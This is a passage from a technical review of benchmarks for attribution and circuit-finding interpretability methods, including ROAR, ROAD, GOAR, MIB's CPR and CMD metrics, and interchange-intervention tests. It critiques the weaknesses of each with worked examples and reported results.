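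However, the probability may drop because the image has lost information or because the holes in it make it unlike anything in the training data. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a picture of a flatworm. The image classifier ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts were missing.

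They also removed the top-ranked regions according to four sets of LIME scores: the network's own, those of a copy trained from a different random start, those of a network with another architecture, and random ones. For ResNet-50, removing regions by any of the four sets changed predictions at about the same rate, so the network's own scores did no better than random ones. The test worked better on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can run with some left out. The transformer's own LIME scores did better than the other three sets.

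### Remove and Retrain

ResNet-50 can't leave out patches, so Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, propose training a new network on the damaged images. Their procedure, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), has five steps:

1. Train a network, and use the attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring share of the pixels with the average colour.
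3. Train a new network with the same architecture, from a random start, on the modified training images.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the modified test images.
5. Repeat this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, training five networks each time.

The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the method scores. The filled-in pixels are no longer unfamiliar, because the new network's training data included them from the start.

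Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 on three sets of photographs: ImageNet (1.28 million training images in many categories), Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They included two controls that don't depend on the network, a random ordering of the pixels and a Sobel filter, which finds edges. Removing a random 90% of the pixels cut the original network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar input.

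These are the accuracies, in percent, after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random order | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
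| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The three basic methods did worse than a random order, except that Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels were removed. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image, did no better than the basic methods. The retrained model still had an accuracy of 65.02% on Birdsnap, almost as high as with no pixels removed. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, beat all the other methods by a wide margin.

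Squaring the scores matters partly because it removes their signs. A ranking by signed scores removes the pixels with the most positive scores first and those with the most negative scores last, although both may be equally informative. Hooker and colleagues found support for this explanation when they ran the reverse test, keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. On Birdsnap, networks trained on only the 10% of pixels with the highest SmoothGrad scores reached 64.64% accuracy, and networks trained on the 10% with the lowest scores reached 65.02%, compared with only about 38% for a random 10%. SmoothGrad's scores are therefore far from random, but the informative pixels are at both ends of the ranking.

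Signs don't explain the whole difference, because when Hooker and colleagues squared a single gradient map without averaging, it did only slightly better than a random order. They had no explanation for the rest of the gain but noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image.

### Class information in the shape of the mask

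Removing pixels can also add information. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good method scores the object's pixels highest, so ROAR paints a grey patch over the object. A new network trained on these images can learn that a grey patch on the left means "left", and reach perfect accuracy even though the object is hidden. ROAR therefore gives worse scores to methods that are better at finding the object.

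Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give this example and analyse the problem with mutual information. I(A; B) is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, in bits, and I(A; B | D) is the same quantity for someone who already knows D. Let C be the class, M the mask (which pixels are missing) and x′ the modified image. Then

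I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the class information in the modified image, which limits the accuracy that retraining can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which is what ROAR should depend on. The second term is the class information in the mask. The third term cancels the second if the mask can't be detected in the image.

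If left and right are equally common, the class is worth one bit. With a perfect method and an uninformative background, the terms are:

| Removed pixels become | Pixel values | Mask | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Something undetectable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

Real masks leak a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on only the masks, without any pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full images. Another small network identified which pixels had the fixed filling colour with almost no errors, so the correction term must be close to zero.

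To fix this, they make the filling harder to detect by setting each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, this gives a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. They then add a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

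The change had a large effect on consistency. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods by removing the highest-scoring pixels first, and again by removing the lowest-scoring pixels first, which should do little damage if the method is good. They measured how well the rankings agreed using Spearman's correlation.

| Comparison of rankings | Fixed colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
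| Highest first and lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients came last of the four Integrated Gradients variants in one removal order and first in the other. When they were replaced with averages of neighbouring pixels, it came first in both. Since retraining then made little difference to the ranking, Rong and colleagues dropped it and called the resulting test Remove and Debias (ROAD). Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of about 65 minutes.

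These correlations show that ROAD is more consistent, but not that it measures the right thing. All eight methods were versions of either Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, so the agreement might be lower for a more varied set. Rong and colleagues also point out that perfect agreement between the two orders may not be desirable, since a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than important ones.

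### A different network, and features that replace each other

ROAR scores an explanation of one network by training another. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features that share a source of noise, four of which contain a signal. They removed the 12 features with no signal first, which is the worst possible order. The accuracy of a least-squares model fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

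The first result can be read as correct about the original model, although Hooker and colleagues treat it as a false alarm that retraining corrects. The 12 features measure the shared noise, and a least-squares model generally gives them some weight in order to subtract that noise from the other four, so the original model did use them. The retrained model could manage without them because it could estimate the noise from the remaining four. ROAR correctly showed where the signal is in the data, but not which features the original model used.

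Redundant features cause a similar problem. Suppose the label is 0 or 1 equally often, x1 and x2 are exact copies of it, and x3 is random. The model outputs x1. Removing a feature means replacing it with a constant.

| Removal order | Original model after 1 and 2 removals | Retrained model after 1 and 2 removals |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 50%, 50% | 100%, 50% |
| x2, x1, x3 | 100%, 50% | 100%, 50% |
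| x1, x3, x2 | 50%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| x3, x1, x2 | 100%, 50% | 100%, 100% |

With the original model, the two orders that start with x1 score best, which is correct because the model uses only x1. ROAR can't distinguish x1 from its copy x2, and gives its best score to any order that removes both before x3. Interventional Shapley values credit only x1, so their ROAR score would depend on how the software breaks the tie between x2 and x3. Conditional Shapley values credit both x1 and x2, so they would always get the best score. ROAR therefore favors attributions that are true to the data over those that are true to the model, although researchers dispute which kind is right.

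Hooker and colleagues recommend removing features at many levels and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy, which would reveal a redundant group. This works in the table, where accuracy falls from 100% to 50% once both copies are gone. But the fall doesn't show which features in the group the original model used. This problem is hard to avoid with photographs because they contain so much redundancy. A random tenth of the pixels was enough for 63.53% accuracy on ImageNet.

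### Post-processing that improves the score

If ROAR measured how much an attribution map reveals about a model, then changing the map without looking at the model or the data should not reliably improve its score. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that it can. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If A is the original map, Ã the altered map, X the input, and Z stands for the model and the explanation method, then

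I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Altering a map without using any other information can't add information about the model. The counterexample has two features, x1 and x2, which are independent coin flips, and the label is x1. The map is (2, 1) if the model relies on x1 and (1, 2) if it relies on x2, so it reveals which feature the model uses. ROAR removes the higher-scoring feature.

We can alter the map by replacing both scores with their sum and subtracting a tiny amount from the second. The sum is 3 in both cases, so the altered map is always something like (3, 2.99) and contains no information about the model. ROAR then always removes x1, and the retrained model, which has only x2, can do no better than guess. This is the best possible ROAR score, even when the original model relied on x2 and the altered map therefore ranks the wrong feature first. For that same model, the original map correctly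 ranks x2 first, so ROAR would remove x2 and keep x1. The retrained model would then have perfect accuracy, which gives the correct map the worst score.

The example is a little artificial, because a model that relied on x2 would be useless at predicting the label. The alteration also succeeds only because it happens to favour the feature that matches the label. Still, the example proves that a better ROAR score doesn't guarantee a more informative map.

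Their experiments suggest that something similar happens with real images. They first compared two controls on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. One control removes random pixels, and the other removes a random rectangle of the same total area. Neither uses information about the network.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
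| 10% | 0.7556 | 0.6586 |
| 30% | 0.7269 | 0.4384 |
| 50% | 0.7099 | 0.2815 |
| 70% | 0.6772 | 0.1705 |
| 90% | 0.6195 | 0.0533 |

The rectangle does far better because a network can often work out a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't work out a whole missing object, such as a bird, that way. A method that removes compact areas therefore has an advantage over one that removes scattered pixels, even if it uses no information about the model. This may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which removed whole objects.

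To test this, Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps before running ROAR and ROAD. They tested nine kinds of map, including controls, on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), removing 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. This gave 81 comparisons between a blurred map and the original.

| Test | Gaussian blur improved the score | Taking the maximum of nearby scores improved it |
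|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

They also measured each mask's total variation, which is low when neighbouring pixels are mostly removed or kept together. Across unblurred maps, total variation alone explained 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, was the exception to the blurring effect.

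The counts show how often blurring helped but not by how much, and some of the differences were small. A more charitable explanation is that blurring could discard information about the model and still give a more accurate ranking of regions, just as averaging ten thermometer readings discards information but usually estimates the temperature better than any one reading. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out. But this explanation can't account for the result for random rectangles, because they contained no information about the model for blurring to improve.

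ROAD has the same problem. It fills a missing pixel from its neighbours, and adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so removing isolated pixels this way removes very little information. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside ROAR scores. Replacing the random-pixel control with random masks as smooth as the tested method's masks would also help.

### Moving the input instead of blanking pixels

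In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) object to removing whole pixels. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in each of two coordinates. ROAR has to blank both coordinates before the classes become indistinguishable. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees puts the whole difference of 1.41 along one coordinate, so blanking that one is enough. The ROAR curve changes even though the data and the correct explanation stay the same.

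Blanking features also doesn't test whether the scores are in the right proportions. If the classes differ by 1 in one coordinate and 2 in another, the scores (1, 2) describe the difference better than (2, 1). But both sets of scores do equally well under ROAR, because accuracy falls only after both coordinates are blanked.

GOAR treats the list of scores as a direction and shifts the input along it by subtracting the scores, making the shift larger at each step. A shifted image may contain faint patterns that reveal its class, as ROAR's masks can, so Park and colleagues add a little noise and then clean the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into realistic ones. They retrain the classifier on the cleaned images and count every example that it has misclassified at any step so far. The count is cumulative because a large shift can move two classes past each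 other, making them easy to separate again.

In an experiment with two clusters in 64 dimensions, Park and colleagues mixed the correct direction with increasing amounts of noise. GOAR scores fell as the noise grew, while ROAR and ROAD gave the same results for good and bad directions. Park and colleagues also used two tables of personal data and one synthetic dataset to correlate each test's results with six measures of agreement with a known answer. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 1.00 for GOAR and from −0.92 to −0.37 for ROAR.

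The negative correlations are striking, but the known answers came from interpretable models such as logistic regression. When those answers are coefficients, they are slopes, and a test that moves the input along the scores also favours slopes. In GOAR's results on real data, the gradient and SmoothGrad consistently came out best.

GOAR is unaffected by rotating the coordinates but is affected by changing their units, so it is also less independent of coordinates than its subtitle, "Coordinate-Invariant", suggests. In the machine-part example, the gradient was (5, −1) with thickness in millimetres and (5, −10) with thickness in centimetres. Subtracting it from the input takes 5 grams off the part and adds either 1 millimetre or 10 centimetres. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable for someone who only wants to rank pixels. They list GOAR's main limitations as the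 computation its diffusion model requires and that model's imperfect cleaning.

### When the tests disagree

Researchers now have many tests, and the choice of test often determines which method ranks first. Tomsett and colleagues compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on a CIFAR-10 classifier. When they removed the highest-scoring pixels first and filled them with the average colour, gradient times input did best. When they filled them with random colours, SHAP did best. When they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, the ranking reversed, and the edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier, was among the best performers.

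They attribute the reversal partly to the signs of the scores. Gradient times input and SHAP give some pixels negative scores, so starting with the lowest-scoring pixels removes the ones that count most strongly against the predicted class rather than the ones that don't matter. The edge detector does better because it gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and filling those with an average colour does little damage.

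Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each test ranked the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The highest value was 0.48, and psychologists often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. A low value doesn't necessarily mean the test is flawed, since one method might be better for images of frogs and another for images of trucks. But it does mean that a method's average score is a poor guide to its quality on the next image.

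One way to check a test is to give it explanations whose quality is known. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, took correct explanations of a logistic regression and assigned more and more of them to the wrong cases. They tried three measures:

| Measure | What it records | Did the score worsen steadily? |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ablation curve | Loss of performance as features are perturbed in order of importance | Yes |
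| Bottleneck distance | How much the set of explanations differs in shape from those of other methods | Not until half were wrong |
| Prediction gap (PGI) | Change in the output after perturbing the top k features | No |

On real tables, the rankings from the three measures showed little agreement. PGI also depended heavily on k. On a dataset of spam emails, Barr and colleagues compared five sets of scores, four from Integrated Gradients with different baselines and one random. One baseline ranked first for k up to 11, another from 12 to 41, and a third after that. The bottleneck distance has a more basic flaw. It gives better scores to methods that resemble the others, so if most methods are bad, a bad one scores best.

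*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison, covering 17 methods and 20 metrics across 7,560 combinations of settings. The metrics include deletion-style tests and measures of stability and simplicity. The paper tests whether the metrics agree on each method's rank more than random rankings would. They usually did for KernelSHAP and two related methods, but in only about 27% of cases for four others, including gradient times input and DeepLIFT. SmoothGrad and VarGrad brought no substantial improvement on the faithfulness tests, which included insertion, deletion and ROAD but not ROAR.

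Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting the average and spread of each method's ranks. The spread is useful, but the average mixes different target quantities, as an average over attribution methods does. The average also depends on how many metrics of each kind someone includes.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that most of this disagreement arises because the metrics define different quantities, not because of measurement error. They rewrite eight metrics as combinations of three choices: which modified inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. For example, comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls without the selected features, and sufficiency measures how well those features alone support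 the output. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever an input contains either of two words. If an input contains both, selecting just one of them gives a perfect result for sufficiency and the worst possible result for comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that users have to justify a metric by what they need the explanation for. Two tests, like two attribution methods, can therefore disagree without either being wrong. The format Shanklin and colleagues use covers only tests that leave the model fixed, so it excludes ROAR.

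### What ROAR measures

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) defines the predictive power of a set of pixels as the best accuracy that any network of a given architecture could reach using only those pixels. In these terms, ROAR estimates the predictive power of the pixels that remain after a method's top-ranked pixels are removed. Its score therefore depends on the dataset, the architecture, the values that replace the removed pixels and the shape of the masks. The original network affects the score only through its attributions, which determine which pixels are removed.

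Shah and colleagues' version of ROAR, DiffROAR, also tests a method's bottom-ranked pixels and subtracts their predictive power from that of the top-ranked pixels. In the Birdsnap figures above, with 10% of the pixels kept, the difference is about zero for SmoothGrad (64.64% − 65.02%) and 43 percentage points for SmoothGrad-Squared (55.32% − 12.40%). DiffROAR therefore distinguishes a ranking with useful pixels at both ends from one with useful pixels only at the top. Like ROAR, it blanks pixels and trains new networks, so the objections about redundancy and masks also apply to it.

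An auditor who wants to know whether an existing model uses a feature shouldn't rely on ROAR, because the retrained model may use a copy of that feature instead. ROAR suits someone who wants to black out parts of photographs before publishing them, so that nobody can train a network to recognise the people in them. Here the test should count any information revealed by the shape of the mask, because a network trained on the published photographs could use it.

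## Tests that intervene inside the model

Some tests, unlike ROAR, keep the original model and change signals inside it while it runs. Researchers can use these tests on circuits, SAE features and directions in activation space, which don't identify pixels or words to remove.

### The faithfulness ratio

The usual way to test a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour is left. Mueller and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

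f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here C is the circuit, m is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, "full" is the intact model, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. The ratio is 0 if the circuit's logit difference equals the empty model's, and 1 if it equals the full model's.

The result can depend on the type of ablation. Suppose a model chooses between two names using three components, A, B and G, and the logit difference between the names is A·G + B. G only scales A's signal and equals 1 on every prompt. On the original prompt, A = 3 and B = 1, so the difference is 4. On a counterfactual prompt with the names swapped, A = −3 and B = −1. One researcher proposes A as the circuit and another proposes B.

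| What replaces the other components | m(empty) | m(A) | m(B) | f for A | f for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values from the counterfactual prompt | −4 | 2 | −2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Averages over both prompts | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Circuit A scores higher than circuit B under counterfactual and mean ablation, but lower under zero ablation. Zero ablation also sets G to 0, which blocks A's signal and gives A a score of 0. That score correctly measures what A does when G is 0, but G is never 0 in the intact model.

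The score also depends on the formula. Barez and colleagues define a sufficiency score as m(C)/m(full), without subtracting the empty model. Under counterfactual ablation, this gives A a score of 2/4 = 0.5 instead of 0.75, although both numbers come from the same runs. They also warn that similar recovery ratios become hard to interpret when the denominator is small. If the full and empty models differ by only 0.1, a circuit that is 0.3 above the empty model scores 3. They write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, but such a figure means little unless the ablation and formula are also given.

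### Two goals under one word

The ratio can also exceed 1 when the denominator is large. Suppose some attention heads together add 5 to the logit difference and another head subtracts 1, so the model's logit difference is again 4. A circuit with only the helpful heads has a larger logit difference than the full model. Counterfactual ablation switches the contribution of the head outside the circuit from −1 to +1, so m(C) = 6 and f = (6 + 4)/8 = 1.25.

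Whether 1.25 is better than 1 depends on the goal. Someone looking for the components that help a model do a task may prefer this circuit, but someone who wants to explain what the model does should include the opposing head. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had used "faithfulness" for both goals. Some had chosen components for one goal and scored them for the other, for example by searching for components with any strong effect and then measuring how well they performed the task.

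Their benchmark, MIB, therefore splits the term into two metrics. Both cover circuits of many sizes, where k is the share of the model's edges in the circuit C_k (a weighted count, so that circuits made of heads or neurons also have a size):

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average height of the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the curve's average distance from 1, and 0 is best. The circuit with f = 1.25 adds more to CPR than a perfect match would, but CMD counts it as an error of 0.25.

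If f never exceeds 1, a circuit that performs better also matches the model more closely, which probably explains why one word came to cover both goals. In that case, CPR and CMD add up to exactly 1, so either can be calculated from the other. For example, *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which proposes another way of finding circuits, reports a CMD of 0.03 and a CPR of 0.97 for an established method on one model. The two measures can rank methods differently only when some circuits outperform the model.

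When circuits do outperform the model, a lead in CPR can be misleading. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its circuit-finding method, JUNTALEARNER, with another, Matryoshka Attribution. On MIB's public test data, Matryoshka Attribution leads on CPR and JUNTALEARNER leads on CMD. Most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead comes from the part of the curve above 1. Matryoshka Attribution is therefore better at finding circuits that outperform the model, which isn't evidence that it explains the model better.

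### Results on pretrained models

Mueller and colleagues tested circuit-finding methods on four language models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks were completing a name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The name task, indirect object identification (IOI), is the John-and-Mary task that Zhang and Nanda used. They also kept a private test set, whose IOI examples use names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

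These are CMD scores for IOI, where lower is better. The test always uses counterfactual ablation.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge exactly | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Edge attribution patching, mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
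| EAP-IG-inputs, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

EAP-IG-inputs, which averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs, did best overall on both CMD and CPR. Uniform gradient sampling learns which edges it can ablate without changing the model's output. It was competitive on CMD but less so on CPR, as expected, because it is trained to match the model. Information flow routes, which compares the vectors that components write and read but doesn't intervene on them, beat random scores in most cases, but not for IOI on Gemma-2 or Llama-3.1.

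More surprisingly, exact patching, which measures the effect of each edge without approximation, scored 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, far worse than methods that only estimate that effect. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it ablates one edge at a time, while the test ablates many at once. The method and the test therefore measure different quantities. If two edges carry the same signal, each can score zero when ablated alone, even if the behaviour needs one of them.

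Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a contest that used MIB's private test set. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. One team averaged the scores of several methods, another discarded edges whose sign varied between samples of the training data, and a third scored whole paths from input to output. These are the scores for IOI on GPT-2, including MIB's own methods:

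| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge exactly | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| Edge attribution patching, counterfactual | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, counterfactual | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 |
| Edges with stable signs | 0.02 | 1.89 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 |

The average of four methods had the strongest CPR scores overall, and the stable-sign method had especially strong CMD scores. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner, because the best method depends on the metric. It can also depend on the model, since the path method did well on GPT-2 but had a CMD of 0.57 and a CPR of 0.35 on Qwen-2.5. Many entries covered only some of the models and tasks, so an overall ranking would compare averages over different tests.

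The two columns can't come from the same circuits. If the average of f is 1.85, its average distance from 1 must be at least 0.85, but the table lists 0.03. Presumably edges are selected differently for each metric, such as those with the most positive scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD. The table therefore doesn't show that EAP-IG-inputs found a single circuit that both matches GPT-2 and outperforms it.

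CMD hardly separates the methods in this table, partly because it gives small circuits little weight. Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and compute the area with the trapezoidal rule. Most of these sizes are close to zero, so they cover little of the area. The circuit with half the edges gets 40% of the weight, while the four circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer share 1.4%. A method could fail completely at those four sizes, match the model perfectly at the rest, and still have a CMD of 0.014. This is a weakness because the smallest circuits are the easiest for people to study. The weights also explain the random score of 0.75 on GPT-2, which is what a method gets if every circuit except the full model scores zero.

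Researchers who use MIB to support a new method should therefore report both metrics, and ideally the whole curve. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, uses CMD to test a replacement for the gradients in edge attribution patching. CMD suits a claim about how closely circuits match the model, but it doesn't show how the method performs on very small circuits.

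### Methods that share the test's ablation

On GPT-2, edge attribution patching has a CMD of 0.03 when it estimates the effects of counterfactual ablation and 0.29 when it estimates the effects of mean ablation. A variant that replaces signals with values trained to do little harm to the model's performance has a CMD of 0.30.

Mueller and colleagues expected this result and give two explanations: counterfactual ablation resembles the test more closely, and it locates the difference between the two prompts more precisely. Only the second is a reason to prefer the method for other purposes. By the first explanation, the other version would have had the advantage if the test had used mean ablation.

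The counterfactual prompt also helps to define the behaviour that a circuit must explain. If it swaps the two names, a component that detects that the next word should be a name has roughly the same value on both prompts, so the test leaves it almost intact even if the circuit omits it. If the counterfactual prompt were about the weather, the same omission could greatly lower the score. Counterfactual ablation therefore tests what made the model choose one name rather than the other, much as a contrastive score does. A circuit found with mean ablation may explain a broader behaviour and score worse as a result.

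A method doesn't always score better when it uses the same ablation as the test. On Qwen-2.5, the two versions have almost the same CMD (0.15 and 0.18), and the mean-ablation version has the better CPR (0.71 against 0.26), even though the test uses counterfactual ablation.

The fairest check would be to score both sets of circuits under both ablations. If the counterfactual circuits also won under mean ablation, the similarity to the test couldn't explain their advantage. If each set won under its own ablation, the two versions would be measuring different things. Scores from a counterfactual test alone can't distinguish these cases.

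Mueller and colleagues make a separate argument for counterfactual ablation, that it sets components only to values they would really take on some input. This rules out cases like G = 0 in the example above. But a combination of values can be unrealistic even if each value is realistic on its own, as when interventional Shapley values combine features from different rows of data.

### Swapping one variable

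MIB also includes a test for methods that locate a concept inside a model. A researcher first writes down an algorithm that the model might use. To add 17 and 25, for example, the model might add the ones digits, carry a one because 7 + 5 is more than 9, and add the tens digits along with the carried one. The researcher then proposes that a particular set of features in the model's activations stores the carried digit.

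An interchange intervention tests the proposal with a second sum, such as 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry:

1. In the algorithm, replace the carried digit for 17 + 25 with the one from 30 + 47. It changes from 1 to 0, so the answer changes from 42 to 32.
2. Run the model on 17 + 25, but give the proposed features the values they have on 30 + 47.
3. Check whether the model now answers 32.

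Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the model and the algorithm give the same answer. The answer 32 is informative because it is not the answer to either sum. The model would answer 42 if the swap had no effect, and 77 if the swap carried over the whole second sum.

Any method that can name a set of features can take this test, so it puts very different methods on one scale. Mueller and colleagues compared several:

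- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions in a layer's activation space and swaps the values along them.
- The SAE method learns which features of a public SAE to swap.
- The neuron method learns which of the layer's original dimensions to swap.
- The full-vector method swaps the whole activation.

These are the accuracies on Llama-3.1, in percent. The first number is the average over layers and the second is for the best layer.

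| What is swapped | Continent of a city | Position of the right choice | Letter of the right choice | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 75, 83 | 77, 91 | 94, 100 | 54, 65 |
| Neurons | 68, 80 | 66, 73 | 86, 100 | 47, 58 |
| SAE features | 64, 72 | 58, 65 | 80, 99 | 38, 55 |
| Full vector | 53, 62 | 46, 68 | 77, 100 | 35, 45 |

DAS did best, but it had the advantage of training its directions to maximise the same accuracy that the test measures, though on different examples. Mueller and colleagues accept this and treat its score as an upper reference point for methods that find features without such training.

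The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer. In both cases, the researchers trained the selection of features on the test's metric, while the features were fixed in advance. SAE features did no better than neurons, which is disappointing for a method meant to find meaningful units. However, the test starts from a concept that a researcher has already named, so it gives little evidence about whether an SAE can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for.

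For the letter of the correct choice, the full vector and DAS both reach 100% in their best layers. But a late layer may already contain the answer, so swapping the full vector there would produce the other answer without isolating the concept. The average over layers separates the methods better here, although it also lowers a method's score for failing in layers that don't contain the concept.

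The low scores for the carried digit are also hard to interpret. Mueller and colleagues find only faint signs of success on Llama-3.1 and chance-level results on Gemma-2. The models may not carry a digit at all, or they may store it in a form none of these methods can find. A low score is evidence against the combination of algorithm, location and features, but it doesn't show which of the three is wrong.

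### An alignment that fits any algorithm

DAS can only rotate or reflect the activation space, so it assumes that the model stores a concept along straight directions. In the shared task, one team added non-linear functions to DAS. On Llama-3.1, this raised average accuracy for a city's continent from 75% to 83% or 84%, depending on the version. Accuracy barely changed for the letter of the right choice, and the version the team tried on the carried digit did no better than plain DAS.

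A more flexible map may find concepts that a rotation misses, but it may also perform the computation that is then attributed to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an unrestricted map can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that can produce it. The network must also be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

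If every input produces unique activations, a flexible enough map can act like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activations, compute the carried digit itself, and output it as a feature. After a swap, it can compute the answer the algorithm would give and select an activation that makes the model produce that answer. The accuracy would be 100% even if the model never computed a carried digit.

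The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on the Pythia family of language models, using an algorithm for the IOI task that first works out the order of the names. With a flexible map, accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the problem also occurs in models that the theorem doesn't cover.

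A linear map's accuracy followed the model's own progress more closely. The 410-million-parameter version started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, and the linear map came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think that models store such information linearly, but that they can't formally justify the inference. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also learn part of the task.

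One defence is to test the map on new data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's accuracy on IOI was low. It had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general variable. Another defence is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights, which shows how much accuracy the map achieves on its own.

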